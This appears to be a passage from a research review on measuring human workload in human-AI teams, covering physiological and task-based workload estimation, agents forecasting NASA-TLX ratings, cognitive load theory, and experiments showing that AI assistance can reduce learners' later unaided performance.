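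In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Mullins and Fiore (2025) applied the idea to a more active kind of assistance. Two teams of 14 soldiers each completed ten simulated combat missions with crewed and robotic vehicles. In half of the missions, software alerted them when it might help to switch tasks or call a new manoeuvre, and let them reassign tasks among themselves. Mullins and Fiore measured workload with NASA-TLX, excluding its performance item, and measured performance by how long the mission took. They describe their score as the difference between the standardised values and do not mention dividing by √2. If they did not divide, their scores are about 1.4 times larger than the full formula gives, but the comparison between missions is unaffected.

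Efficiency rose with the software, from −0.27 to −0.07 in one team and from −0.70 to 0.00 in the other, whose members knew each other less well. Mullins and Fiore suggest that the software made up for this lack of familiarity, but with only two teams, any other difference between them could also explain that team's larger gain. Commanders benefited much less than drivers and gunners, probably because they had to evaluate the software's suggestions before passing them on.

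The result is weaker evidence than 28 soldiers and ten missions might suggest. All members of a team share the same mission time, so the performance half of the score is based on only 20 missions. Mullins and Fiore also report only the combined score, so the improvement could come from faster missions, lower workload or both. Mission time is also a risky measure of performance because operators who stop checking an AI's suggestions will probably finish sooner and feel less loaded, which will raise their efficiency score even if the suggestions are bad.

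### Why a team's workload is not an average

The commanders' results show why individual scores can be a poor measure of how well a team is doing. A commander may work harder so that 13 other people can work better, which benefits the team even though the commander's own efficiency hardly changes.

Averaging the members' workload scores can hide an overloaded member. If the commander of a six-person team scores 95 and everyone else scores 35, the average is 45, the same as in a team where everyone scores 45 and can take on more work. But in the first team, decisions build up waiting for the commander while five people with plenty of spare capacity wait for orders. Those five cannot help unless they have the commander's information, skills and authority.

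*Team Workload in Action Teams* (2026) reviews experiments on teams of specialists who depend closely on one another, such as surgical or military command teams. It found that researchers still mostly average members' workload scores, though a few look at how unevenly the workload is spread or which members carry it. The review also found signs that raising demands has nonlinear effects on both individuals and teams, so the same extra work may do little harm at first and a lot later. An average captures this poorly, because ten extra points raise it by the same amount whether the member was idle or already overloaded.

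A team's average workload rating seems to be less informative when its members depend on each other. In an experiment in *Team Workload in Action Teams: Exploring the Impact of Interdependence*, 40 teams of three fought simulated forest fires. In some teams, each member had a helicopter, a bulldozer and a fire engine, so they could do every part of the job alone. In others, one member had all the helicopters, another all the bulldozers and the third all the fire engines. Teammates' workload ratings differed more in these specialised teams.

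Teamwork also takes effort beyond the work itself, and the Team Workload Questionnaire includes questions specifically about that effort. The version in *Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness*, a study of a cyber-security exercise, covers communication, coordination, support, emotion, monitoring of the team's performance, and the division of time between teamwork and one's own task. The questions cover more than individual work, but each answer still describes one person's experience.

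Performance measures also show losses from teamwork. *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* compared pairs with a benchmark for two members who work in parallel without helping or hindering each other. Pairs missed less than individuals did, but human-human pairs fell short of the benchmark. Human-machine pairs fell slightly further short of it, which means the machine added less than its full capacity.

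Averaging makes even less sense in a human-AI team, because an AI doesn't have limited human attention to rate. If one person supervises four agents, the team's workload depends mainly on that person. The agents may have plenty of computing power left, but their work stops when they need an answer and the person is busy.

### Forecasting ratings with simulated users

An AI that could predict how much work a request would cause could choose a better time to make it. Kuo and colleagues tested whether AI agents can forecast NASA-TLX ratings before a person attempts a task. In their study, 162 people, 54 per task, drafted emails, shopped on a mock website or questioned a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did three versions of their task: a basic one, one that was inherently harder, and one that was presented poorly, for example with walls of text or a chatbot that kept repeating itself.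 After each version they filled in NASA-TLX, which the researchers scored without weights.

Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks. Some only read the materials, while others wrote the emails, clicked through the website or talked to the chatbot. The researchers told some agents to rate the task as an AI estimating a human's workload and others to imagine being the human. Agents that did the task and imagined being human matched people's ratings best. Their ratings correlated with human ratings on all three tasks, most strongly on the chatbot task (r = 0.834, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

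The correlation is less impressive than it looks. It compares group averages, not individuals, and it includes all six scales. An agent could get part of the way to a high correlation just by knowing that office tasks demand more mental than physical work. The averages themselves, converted here to a scale from 0 to 100, show larger problems:

| Task | Raters | Basic | Harder task | Poorer presentation |
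|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Emails | Agents | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Website | Agents | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot | Agents | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agents correctly rated both changes as adding work, but they greatly underestimated the workload of the two text-based tasks. Kuo and colleagues reduced such errors by fitting a line that converts agents' ratings into human ones. However, they measured the improvement on the same data they used to fit the line, so the correction may work less well on new tasks.

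No such correction can fix the order of the ratings. On the website, people found the poorer presentation more tiring than the harder task, while the agents predicted the opposite. One likely reason is that the agents overlooked an irritating feature of the poorer version, which showed product names only when the user moved the mouse over them. The agents also reversed the order for emails, although the difference between people's ratings there was too small to be statistically reliable. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 made the same reversal on the email task, so it isn't unique to Gemini. Kuo and colleagues conclude that agents may be able to judge whether a design change adds work, but may not reliably judge which of two changes adds more.

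They also built a browser extension that labels incoming emails green, yellow or red according to the forecast workload, so a busy person can answer the green ones and leave the rest for later. Users can adjust the forecasts by rating a few emails. The only trial so far is two months of informal use by one of the researchers. An AI could time its questions to an operator in a similar way, but it would need forecasts for that operator, who may be tired or new to the job. The experiments compared forecasts with averages over groups of 18 people, and individuals often differed from those averages. Only 16 of the 54 people who drafted emails, and 11 of the 54 who used the website, ranked the two more demanding versions the same way the agents had.

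## Estimating workload from the body and from the task

An AI cannot learn from a forecast for the average person how busy a particular dispatcher is right now. Asking the dispatcher would interrupt the work, and their performance can stay good until just before it fails. Signals from the body avoid both problems. Zhang, Li and Wang (2020), in *Instantaneous mental workload assessment using time–frequency analysis and semi-supervised learning*, point out that these signals arrive continuously and can be recorded without disturbing the task. They add that some workplaces, such as nuclear power plants, offer little performance data. The task also leaves a continuous record, such as which alarms are open and what the operator has clicked on, and collecting it requires no sensors.

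### What the signals record

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the small voltages that brain cells produce when many fire together. Software separates the recording into rhythms of different speeds. Theta rhythms, at four to eight cycles per second, often strengthen when workload is high, as Abdelrahman, Chew and colleagues (2026) note in *Hybrid deep learning for mental workload classification using EEG*. The increase is usually clearest over the front of the brain. Alpha rhythms, at eight to 13 cycles per second, are strong in a calm, awake person and tend to weaken over the upper back of the head (the parietal region) during concentration. The brain's voltages change within a fraction of a second, but measuring a rhythm's strength takes longer, because two seconds contain only eight to 16 theta cycles. Blinks and a clenched jaw produce voltages much larger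 than the brain's own, and closing the eyes strengthens alpha whatever the workload.

The pupil widens when a person thinks hard, usually by less than half a millimetre and within a second or two. A camera can measure this from a distance, so the operator doesn't have to wear anything. But light can change the pupil by several millimetres. If a dispatcher looks from a dark map to a bright white form, the pupil may shrink even though the form takes more mental effort.

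Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the reading indicates the oxygen level in the front of the brain, which is important for working memory. When this region works harder, it receives more oxygen than it uses and the level rises. The blood supply takes several seconds to respond, which makes fNIRS slower than EEG. Breathing, changes in posture and blood flow in the skin of the forehead also affect the reading.

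Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to fall during mental effort. Shahriar (2025), in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, uses a common measure of it, the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. Intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds differ by 50, 60 and 50, so the variability is about 54 milliseconds. For intervals of 800, 810, 795 and 805, it is about 12. A real measurement needs far more beats. Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025), in *REVELIO*, note that heart-rate variability changes over 30 seconds or more, so it cannot reveal a ten-second peak in workload. Exercise, breathing and stress also change it.

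The best signal depends on the task. Oppelt and colleagues compared several signals, though not EEG or fNIRS, in 83 people. Some drove in a simulator and others played two video games. Both groups also took a memory test in which they had to spot when a symbol matched the one shown one, two or three steps earlier. Models then classified periods as low or high load in people whose data they had not been trained on. The table shows the probability that a model scored a random high-load period higher than a random low-load one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

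| Signal | Memory test | Driving | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Heart's electrical activity | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Eye movement | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Facial expression | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

Pupil size was the best of these signals for the memory test and the games, but the worst for driving. Eye movement worked well for driving, probably because harder driving requires more looking around.

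Many researchers combine signals, as Rauffet (2021) does with bodily and behavioural data in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*. Adding sensors does not always help much. One type of model tested by Oppelt and colleagues scored 0.83 across all tasks using eye tracking alone. Adding heart, skin, muscle and breathing sensors left the score at 0.83, and also adding facial expressions raised it to 0.87.

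### From recording to estimate

A heart sensor may produce 2,000 numbers a second, which software has to reduce to a single estimate of workload. The software first cleans the signal. Abdelrahman and colleagues, for example, kept only EEG rhythms between one and 40 cycles per second and removed interference from the power supply. They then removed the part of the recording that came from the eyes, using independent component analysis, which splits a recording into parts that vary independently.

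The software then standardises each reading against a personal baseline, the person's own average and standard deviation, because people differ even at rest. A pupil diameter of 4.0 mm is two standard deviations above average for someone whose diameter averages 3.6 mm with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. The same diameter is one standard deviation below average for someone with an average of 4.4 mm and a standard deviation of 0.4 mm.

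A baseline is harder to set in live use. Oppelt and colleagues calculated each person's average over a whole task, including parts that a live system would not have seen yet. When they used only the 40 seconds of data behind each estimate, the score fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81. The activity during the baseline also matters. If people sit still for it and then play a game, a model can score well just by detecting hand movement. For the games, the researchers therefore recorded a baseline while participants watched a video of the game and pressed buttons at random.

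The software then extracts features, which are summary numbers such as the strength of theta relative to all other rhythms. A classifier uses these features to distinguish states such as low and high workload. According to *Block-Wise Domain Adaptation for Workload Prediction from fNIRS Data*, older classifiers such as support vector machines depend on features that researchers select by hand, while deep learning models can learn features from the data.

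A classifier learns from recordings already labelled as low or high workload. Zhang and colleagues explain that labelling is slow and error-prone because it means weighing ratings, performance and other evidence together. They reduce the effort by training on a few labelled recordings and many unlabelled ones. Most experimenters take a shortcut and use task difficulty as the label. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026), a study of 11 people, acknowledges that its "easy" and "hard" labels describe the task and not the workload participants felt.

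This shortcut matters because the same task puts more load on a novice than on an expert. Oppelt and colleagues compared their models' estimates with NASA-TLX ratings from the memory test. Both rose as the test got harder, but the estimates did not track the ratings once difficulty was accounted for. The models had apparently learned the test's difficulty rather than how hard each person found it. An adaptive system could often determine that difficulty without putting sensors on anyone.

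### Steady estimates and prompt ones

The last step is to smooth the estimate over a window of time, because single readings fluctuate. Averaging four times as many independent readings halves the random error, but it also makes the estimate slower to reflect changes in workload.

For example, if an operator's true workload jumps from 20 to 80 on a 100-point scale, and the AI steps in when the average over the last 40 seconds reaches 70, it steps in 33 seconds after the jump, when five sixths of the window lies after it. With a ten-second window, the delay is only eight seconds, but the average contains twice as much random error, so it will more often cross 70 by accident. The longer window can also miss a peak. If the workload returns to 20 after 30 seconds, the 40-second average never gets above 65, so the AI doesn't step in.

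Oppelt and colleagues measured this trade-off for windows of 5 to 90 seconds. One of their models scored 0.74 with 5 seconds of data, 0.79 with 40 and 0.82 with 90. They settled on 40 seconds, with a new estimate every 20 seconds. Abdelrahman and colleagues chose 10 seconds for EEG, the length of each question in their test. Very long windows can reduce accuracy because they mix periods of high and low workload.

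### Estimating workload from task events

In 1979, Chu and Rouse's computer estimated workload by counting waiting tasks. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, tested a more detailed version of the idea. They had 46 people look after three, five or seven simulated drones in two one-hour sessions on different days. Each drone used 5% of its fuel per second. Participants could check a drone's fuel by holding the mouse over it, and could refuel it only when the level was below 25%, which left five seconds before it crashed. They gained points for refuelling on time and lost points for crashes, refuelling too early and unnecessary checks.

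Boehm and colleagues measured workload by adding a secondary task. They taped a small buzzer to each participant's shoulder. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and the participant pressed a pedal in response. The researchers chose this measure over bodily signals partly because of an earlier driving experiment by Strayer and colleagues, which compared how strongly three measures responded to differences in workload. On a scale from 0 to 1, NASA-TLX scored 0.95, a similar buzzer task 0.76 and an EEG measure 0.33.

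Participants responded more slowly and missed more buzzes when they had more drones, as expected. The researchers then tried to predict each response from what had happened in the previous few seconds. Knowing whether an event such as a fuel check had occurred helped little, but counting the events worked better. Participants responded more slowly if, within three seconds, they had made several well-timed fuel checks or had tried several times to refuel too early. Boehm and colleagues suggest that people who have lost track of the fuel levels check more often to catch up.

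The fleet's fuel level was also a good predictor when low tanks counted for more. The researchers took the fourth root of each drone's fuel level, averaged the roots and raised the result to the fourth power. Three drones at 90%, 50% and 10% score 39, while three at 50% score 50 despite having the same plain average, because the drone at 10% is close to crashing. A drop of one standard deviation in this score slowed responses about as much as two extra drones. So workload varied substantially within seconds, even when the number of drones stayed the same.

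It is harder to say how accurate the predictions were. Boehm and colleagues fitted their models to some participants and tested them on others, which is a demanding test, but they compared the models by prediction error and did not report how often a model would correctly identify overload. The event counts and fuel score improved predictions of how fast people responded to a buzz, but not of whether they missed it, which the best models predicted using only the number of drones and the time on task. This is a serious gap because a missed buzz may be the clearest sign of overload, although participants may also have forgotten about the buzzer. The researchers also excluded seven people on the first day and five on the second for missing a large share of the buzzes, and these people may have been the most overloaded.

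The fuel score and event counts also predicted crashes in the next five seconds better than simple events did. This is weaker evidence about workload than it sounds, because drones low on fuel are likely to crash whether or not the operator is overloaded.

The method's main advantage is that operators need the buzzer only while researchers are building the model. Afterwards, the software can estimate workload from the task alone. For a dispatcher, it might count unanswered alarms and how often the dispatcher reopens the same diagram. But it would not account for the dispatcher also being on the phone, and each job would need a new model. The model can also go out of date. Participants responded about 4% to 5% faster on the second day, so a model fitted to beginners would probably overestimate their workload once they had practised.

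### Accuracy on new people

Published accuracy figures vary widely, largely because researchers test their models in different ways. The easiest method is to cut everyone's recordings into short pieces, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest, so the same people appear in both the training and test data. If one participant's heart beat faster during the hard task because she had just climbed the stairs, the model can learn to treat her faster heart rate as a sign of high workload and label her test pieces correctly without detecting workload.

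Overlapping pieces make this worse. Shahriar cut wristband recordings into ten-second pieces starting every five seconds, so each piece shared half its data with the next. If software randomly assigns 80% of these pieces to training, there is a 96% chance that a test piece with two neighbours has at least one of them in the training set, in which case the model has already trained on at least half of the test piece's data.

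In the stricter method, researchers leave one or more people's data out of training and test the model on those people. *Practical flow state detection* (2026), which used EEG headbands to detect absorption in a task rather than workload, reports 97% accuracy when pieces from the same person could appear in both the training and test data, and at most 82.75% on new people. Shahriar reports a much larger drop for telling mental load from rest, from 98.5% to 49.9%, which is no better than chance. Shahriar describes the first test as also keeping people separate, but if it did, such a large drop is difficult to explain.

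In Hussein and Ouf's *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026), a model distinguished easy from difficult teaching videos with up to 78.5% accuracy. The study had only nine learners and split their EEG recordings into segments of at most a fifth of a second, so a two-minute video yields at least 600 segments. Hussein and Ouf call this kind of test optimistic and argue that testing on new people should be standard, but they report no accuracy for new people. The 90.8% reported in *EEG-Based Cognitive Load Classification During Landmark-Based VR Navigation* (2025) also overstates typical performance, because it comes from the model's best test round and the average was lower.

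Figures for new people are usually lower. Oppelt and colleagues got between 74% and 79% for low against high load, depending on the task and the type of model. Abdelrahman and colleagues report 83.9% for four levels of workload in 48 people, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common levels. But each person contributed only one recording at rest and one during a task, and the researchers labelled the task recording low, medium or high from that person's own rating. The study therefore didn't test whether the model could follow one person from low to high workload as the task got harder, as an adaptive system must.

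Accuracy also varies widely between people. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) tested a model for wearable sensors on each of 21 people after training it on the others. Its average accuracy for detecting effort was 72%, with both states weighted equally, but it ranged from 35% for one person to 99% for another. A company that relied on the average when buying such a system could give some operators a detector that is wrong more often than right.

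New tasks can be an even bigger problem than new people. When Oppelt and colleagues left the driving task out of training, the score on driving fell from 0.88 to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. The model was also badly overconfident, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 7 to 45 percentage points. Scores on the memory test and the two games fell much less, by 0.05 to 0.09.

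One solution is to train a separate model for each operator. Boehm and colleagues describe an early example by Humphrey and Kramer, who recorded the brain's responses to task events in 12 people. Their models distinguished low from high workload with 90% accuracy for every participant, using between five and 12 responses at a time. But Humphrey and Kramer trained the models on the odd-numbered events and tested them on the even-numbered ones, or the reverse, so the training and test data came from the same recordings. A fairer test would use recordings from a later day, when the operator's sleep, caffeine intake and sensor placement may differ. *SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework* uses a public dataset that makes this possible, with 15 people who each did the same tasks in three sessions a week apart.

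### Why most alarms can be false

Even 75% accuracy may be much less useful than it sounds, because overload is probably rare in most jobs. Take 1,000 readings from an operator who is overloaded 10% of the time, and a detector that is right 75% of the time in both states:

| | Overloaded | Not overloaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| No alarm | 25 | 675 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

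Only 75 of the 300 alarms (25%) are correct. The detector makes mistakes at the same rate in both states, but the operator spends nine times as long in the state where a mistake produces a false alarm. Experiments can hide this problem because they often include similar amounts of high and low workload. With 500 readings in each state, 75% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Catching more overloads would barely help. Even if the detector caught all 100, it would still raise 225 false alarms, and only 31% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector were instead right 95% of the time when the operator is not overloaded, it would raise only 45 false alarms, and 63% of its alarms would be correct.

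A designer could also have the system wait for two alarms in a row before responding. If the errors were independent, about half of its alarms would then be correct (56 of 112 per 1,000 pairs of readings). But it would miss 44 of every 100 overloads instead of 25, and it would respond later. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. A bright screen that distorts one reading will probably distort the next, and readings that use overlapping windows share some of their data.

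Whether 25% is good enough depends on what the AI does in response. Grouping a dispatcher's alarms by cause does little harm if the dispatcher had time to spare. Taking a decision away from the dispatcher is more serious, especially if three out of four such interventions are unnecessary.

### Signals that respond to more than workload

A signal is sensitive to workload if it changes when workload changes, and specific to workload if nothing else changes it. Researchers can show sensitivity by making a task harder and watching the signal. Specificity is much harder to show, because they would have to rule out everything else that might have changed with the task.

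Bodily signals that change with workload often change with other things too. Shahriar used the same wristband to detect mental load, stress and exercise, and *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* used an earpiece to assess both stress and workload. A model trained only to separate low from high workload has no category for physical exertion, so it has to classify a dispatcher who has just run up the stairs as having either low or high workload.

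Facial expressions in the study by Oppelt and colleagues show how a signal can mislead. Models using them to estimate load on the memory test scored 0.85 among participants in the driving study, but only 0.51 among those in the gaming study. Both groups took the same test, so the high score probably reflected something about the first group or its recording sessions. In the driving task, all the low-load periods came from rest, so a model could score well by recognising that someone was driving. The researchers could also tell from their models' internal data which of the two studies a person had taken part in, with a score of 0.77 to 0.81, although the models hadn't been trained to distinguish them.

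Designers can reduce such errors by measuring the likely causes. Oppelt and colleagues measured the brightness during each task, which ranged from 46 to 60 lux, because even small differences might affect the pupil. A live system could similarly use a light or motion sensor to detect when a reading should be ignored. It could also check readings against task events, since a wide pupil is better evidence of overload when eight alarms are waiting than when none are. But these signals, like NASA-TLX, don't separate useful effort from wasted effort.

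### Privacy and consent

Signals that are not specific to workload can also reveal things operators would rather keep private. A heart recording may show an irregular heartbeat, and a video of someone's face identifies them. Oppelt and colleagues told participants which signals they would record and how they would store and share the data, and asked for separate written consent to use it in publications. The public dataset excludes anyone who refused to share their data.

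Consent is more difficult in a workplace, where an employee may not feel free to refuse. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* recommends involving users, ethicists and experts in the field in the design of such systems. It also warns against relying on automated estimates in high-stakes decisions without human oversight. Estimating workload from task events avoids body sensors but requires a detailed log of what each operator does. An employer could use the same log to judge who is slow, so operators need to know who can see it and for what purpose.

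## Why too much effort, or too little, reduces what people learn

Even a perfect workload sensor could not detect whether an operator was learning. A trainee dispatcher may be near full capacity because she is working out how one fault led to another, or because she has to collect the details from four screens. Only the first kind of effort is likely to make the next fault easier to diagnose.

### Cognitive load theory

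Cognitive load theory began as an attempt to explain why students can solve many mathematics problems and still learn little about how to solve them. The psychologist John Sweller offered an explanation in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). Experts have schemas, which are memories of types of problem and the steps that solve them. A schema lets an expert treat many details as a single item, much like the chunks that ease the load on working memory. Novices have no schema, so they search for a solution. They compare their current position with the goal and look for a step that would narrow the gap. If they cannot take that step yet, they set a smaller goal first.

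This search often succeeds, but the novice has to keep the goal, the smaller goals, the current position and the possible steps in mind at once. That leaves little working memory for noticing what type of problem it was and why the steps worked, so the novice reaches the answer without building a schema.

Sweller supported this argument with a computer model and an experiment on trigonometry problems. Some students had to find one particular unknown, while others calculated as many unknowns as they could, so they did not need to work backwards from a goal. The students with a specific goal remembered the preceding problem and its solution less accurately, which suggests that searching for a solution had used up more of their working memory.

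Later versions of the theory divide the load on working memory into three types (summarised in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar, 2026). Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, extraneous load from how it is presented, and germane load is the effort of building schemas. For the trainee dispatcher, understanding how three faults interact is intrinsic load, switching between screens is extraneous load, and working out a general rule about such faults is germane load.

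Suppose understanding the faults takes up 50% of her working memory and switching between screens takes up 45%, leaving 5% for working out the rule. If a better display cuts the switching to 10%, she has 40% left. But she may not use it to work out the rule. She could just as easily close the fault and think about something else, in which case the better display has made her work easier without helping her learn.

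### Difficulties that improve retention

Research on memory suggests that making practice as easy as possible can reduce long-term learning, although cognitive load theory can seem to recommend it. Bergh and Vassar note that people often remember more in the long term when they have to generate or retrieve information than when they practise under conditions that maximise immediate performance. The psychologist Robert Bjork called such obstacles "desirable difficulties". For example, a trainee who reads a fault procedure once and then tries four times to recall it will probably remember more of it a month later than one who rereads it five times, even though the one who rereads it will probably recite it better that same afternoon.

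The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern effort spent on different things. Recalling the procedure is practice at something the trainee will have to do in an emergency. Switching between screens is practice only at switching between screens. (If the real control room has the same four screens, that may be a skill worth having, so the same effort can be wasted in one job and useful in another.)

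They still give different advice about whether a learner should struggle with a problem or see the solution, and the better choice depends on what the learner already knows. A novice who has never seen a cascading fault has nothing to recall and can only search for a solution, so a worked example is likely to teach more. A veteran already has a schema for the fault, so reading the same example takes up attention without adding anything and replaces a chance to practise. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices can hinder people with more experience. An AI that explains every fault could therefore help a trainee at first and hold the same person back months later. Experience is specific to a topic, so a veteran may need the explanations again when the company installs new equipment.

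### Can researchers measure the types of load separately?

If an AI could measure the three types of load separately, it could reduce extraneous load and leave germane load alone. *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Different Types of Cognitive Load* (Leppink et al., 2013) describes a ten-item questionnaire meant to measure each type separately in students at statistics lectures. The answers fell into three groups that matched the three types.

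*More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) also reports the types of load separately, for students who took notes with three levels of AI help. Extraneous load differed between the levels but intrinsic load did not differ significantly, as the theory predicts when the help changes and the content stays the same. Students scored higher on the later test with the middle level of help than with fully automated notes or minimal help.

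Critics doubt that such ratings measure separate things. De Jong (2010), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Educational Research, and Instructional Design*, objects that researchers can assign the types after the fact, calling the load germane if students worked hard and learned, and extraneous if they worked hard and did not. The theory can then explain any result, which makes it impossible to test. Students may also be poor judges of the difference, since someone struggling with a bad explanation can easily conclude that the topic is hard. Sweller himself later stopped treating germane load as a separate source and redefined it as the working memory that a learner devotes to the material.

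In practice, most studies measure only the total, with NASA-TLX or a single question about mental effort. The total can hide what matters for learning, as in this invented example of three trainees, where each number is a percentage of working memory:

| Trainee | Understanding the fault | Switching between screens | Working out the rule | Total workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
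| B | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

A and B both have a workload score of 70, but only A is working out the rule. C has a score of 40 and learns no more than B. If an AI lowered B's score to 40, it would remove wasted effort, but the same reduction for A would remove the learning.

### What AI help takes away

AI help can do either of these things. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which AI help seems to have removed wasted effort. Among 274 people working on mathematics problems, those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. Someone who is stuck gets little useful practice, so an explanation can let them practice more.

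Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, draw on an older distinction between two ways of asking for help. A student can ask how to approach a problem and then continue alone, or can ask for the complete answer. The second is offloading, and it hands over the work the student was meant to practise. But offloading work that is not central to the goal can free capacity for the main task.

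### Three experiments in which people lost their AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of experiments on this question, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so these participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and both groups did the last three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that a person had stopped trying.

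The second experiment was similar, with 667 people and several improvements. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admission test. Its 201 participants answered five questions with or without AI and then three unaided. The table shows the average proportion of the final three problems that people solved or skipped.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
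|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first result is the most striking but also the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who could not do them could still pass this check by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) but only six of the 191 with it (3%). The group without AI had therefore probably lost many of its weakest members before the test, which could account for the entire gap. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the final problems, the full groups would have averaged 0.55 with AI and 0.54 without.

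Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and designed the second experiment to avoid it. Everyone first did three easy problems unaided, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and later took it away, so that both groups saw their screen change. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to six, but was still statistically significant. Six points on three problems is about one fewer correct answer for every six people. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

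It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects learning. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so in the second experiment extra skipping could explain up to half of the gap. People who have just lost a tool that gave instant answers may be annoyed, or may see little reason to work through a fraction by hand for no extra pay. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, which makes unaided work feel harder. That explanation fits the reading experiment better than lost practice does, because practicing on five questions is unlikely to improve anyone's reading much. Participants also took the test right after losing the AI, so the effect might have worn off within the hour.

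In the second experiment, 61% of people said they had mainly asked the AI for direct answers. They later solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who said they had not used it. This is a correlation and doesn't establish that asking for answers caused the lower scores, because people chose how to use the AI.

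The 0.89 solved by people who ignored the AI is a reason for caution. They practised unaided, much like the group that never had it, yet that group solved only 0.77. The AI is unlikely to have caused this difference. More likely, people who turn down answers are better at fractions or more motivated than average, and people who ask for them may be worse or less motivated. The groups' scores on the opening problems did not differ significantly, but there were only three problems, all easy, so they measured ability crudely.

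### Evidence from puzzles, classrooms and programming

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, got around part of this problem by varying the points deducted for help. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. In the middle phase, some could give up a fraction of a point to have the AI reveal one object's position. People asked for help about twice as often when the deduction was small as when it was large. Those with the small deduction also improved less between the unaided phases at the start and end. Their speed rose by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the large deduction and 1.95 for those without AI.

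These differences are suggestive at best. The differences in requests, and in improvement between cheap help and no AI, passed only a lenient statistical threshold, and final accuracy was about the same in all groups. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before asking for help gained more ability. The number of requests made no clear difference after accounting for this share and for initial ability. So asking for help after a serious attempt may do little harm, although this too is a correlation.

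The experiments last an hour at most. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for effects over years in records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Among high-school students it fell by 31%, and among ten-year-olds it did not detectably change.

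Evidence from placement tests makes it unlikely that students simply became more efficient. Response times on word problems fell when students took the test unsupervised but stayed level when someone was watching. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For example, a drop of this size would lower the share of students answering correctly from 70% to about 64%. The estimate is imprecise (the plausible range runs from 2% to 44%), and the researchers could not see which students had used AI, so they inferred its use from the pattern.

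*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from a field experiment in high-school mathematics. The researchers gave nearly a thousand students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version with safeguards for learning, or no AI. Compared with students without AI, practice grades were 48% higher for those with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher for those with the version with safeguards. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards largely prevented this loss.

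The guarded chatbot prevented harm and is often cited as a success. Its students more than doubled their practice grades, but Maier and colleagues point out that research on such safeguards has not yet shown that students who practice with them perform better unaided than students who practice without AI. Practice grades were therefore a poor guide to learning with either chatbot.

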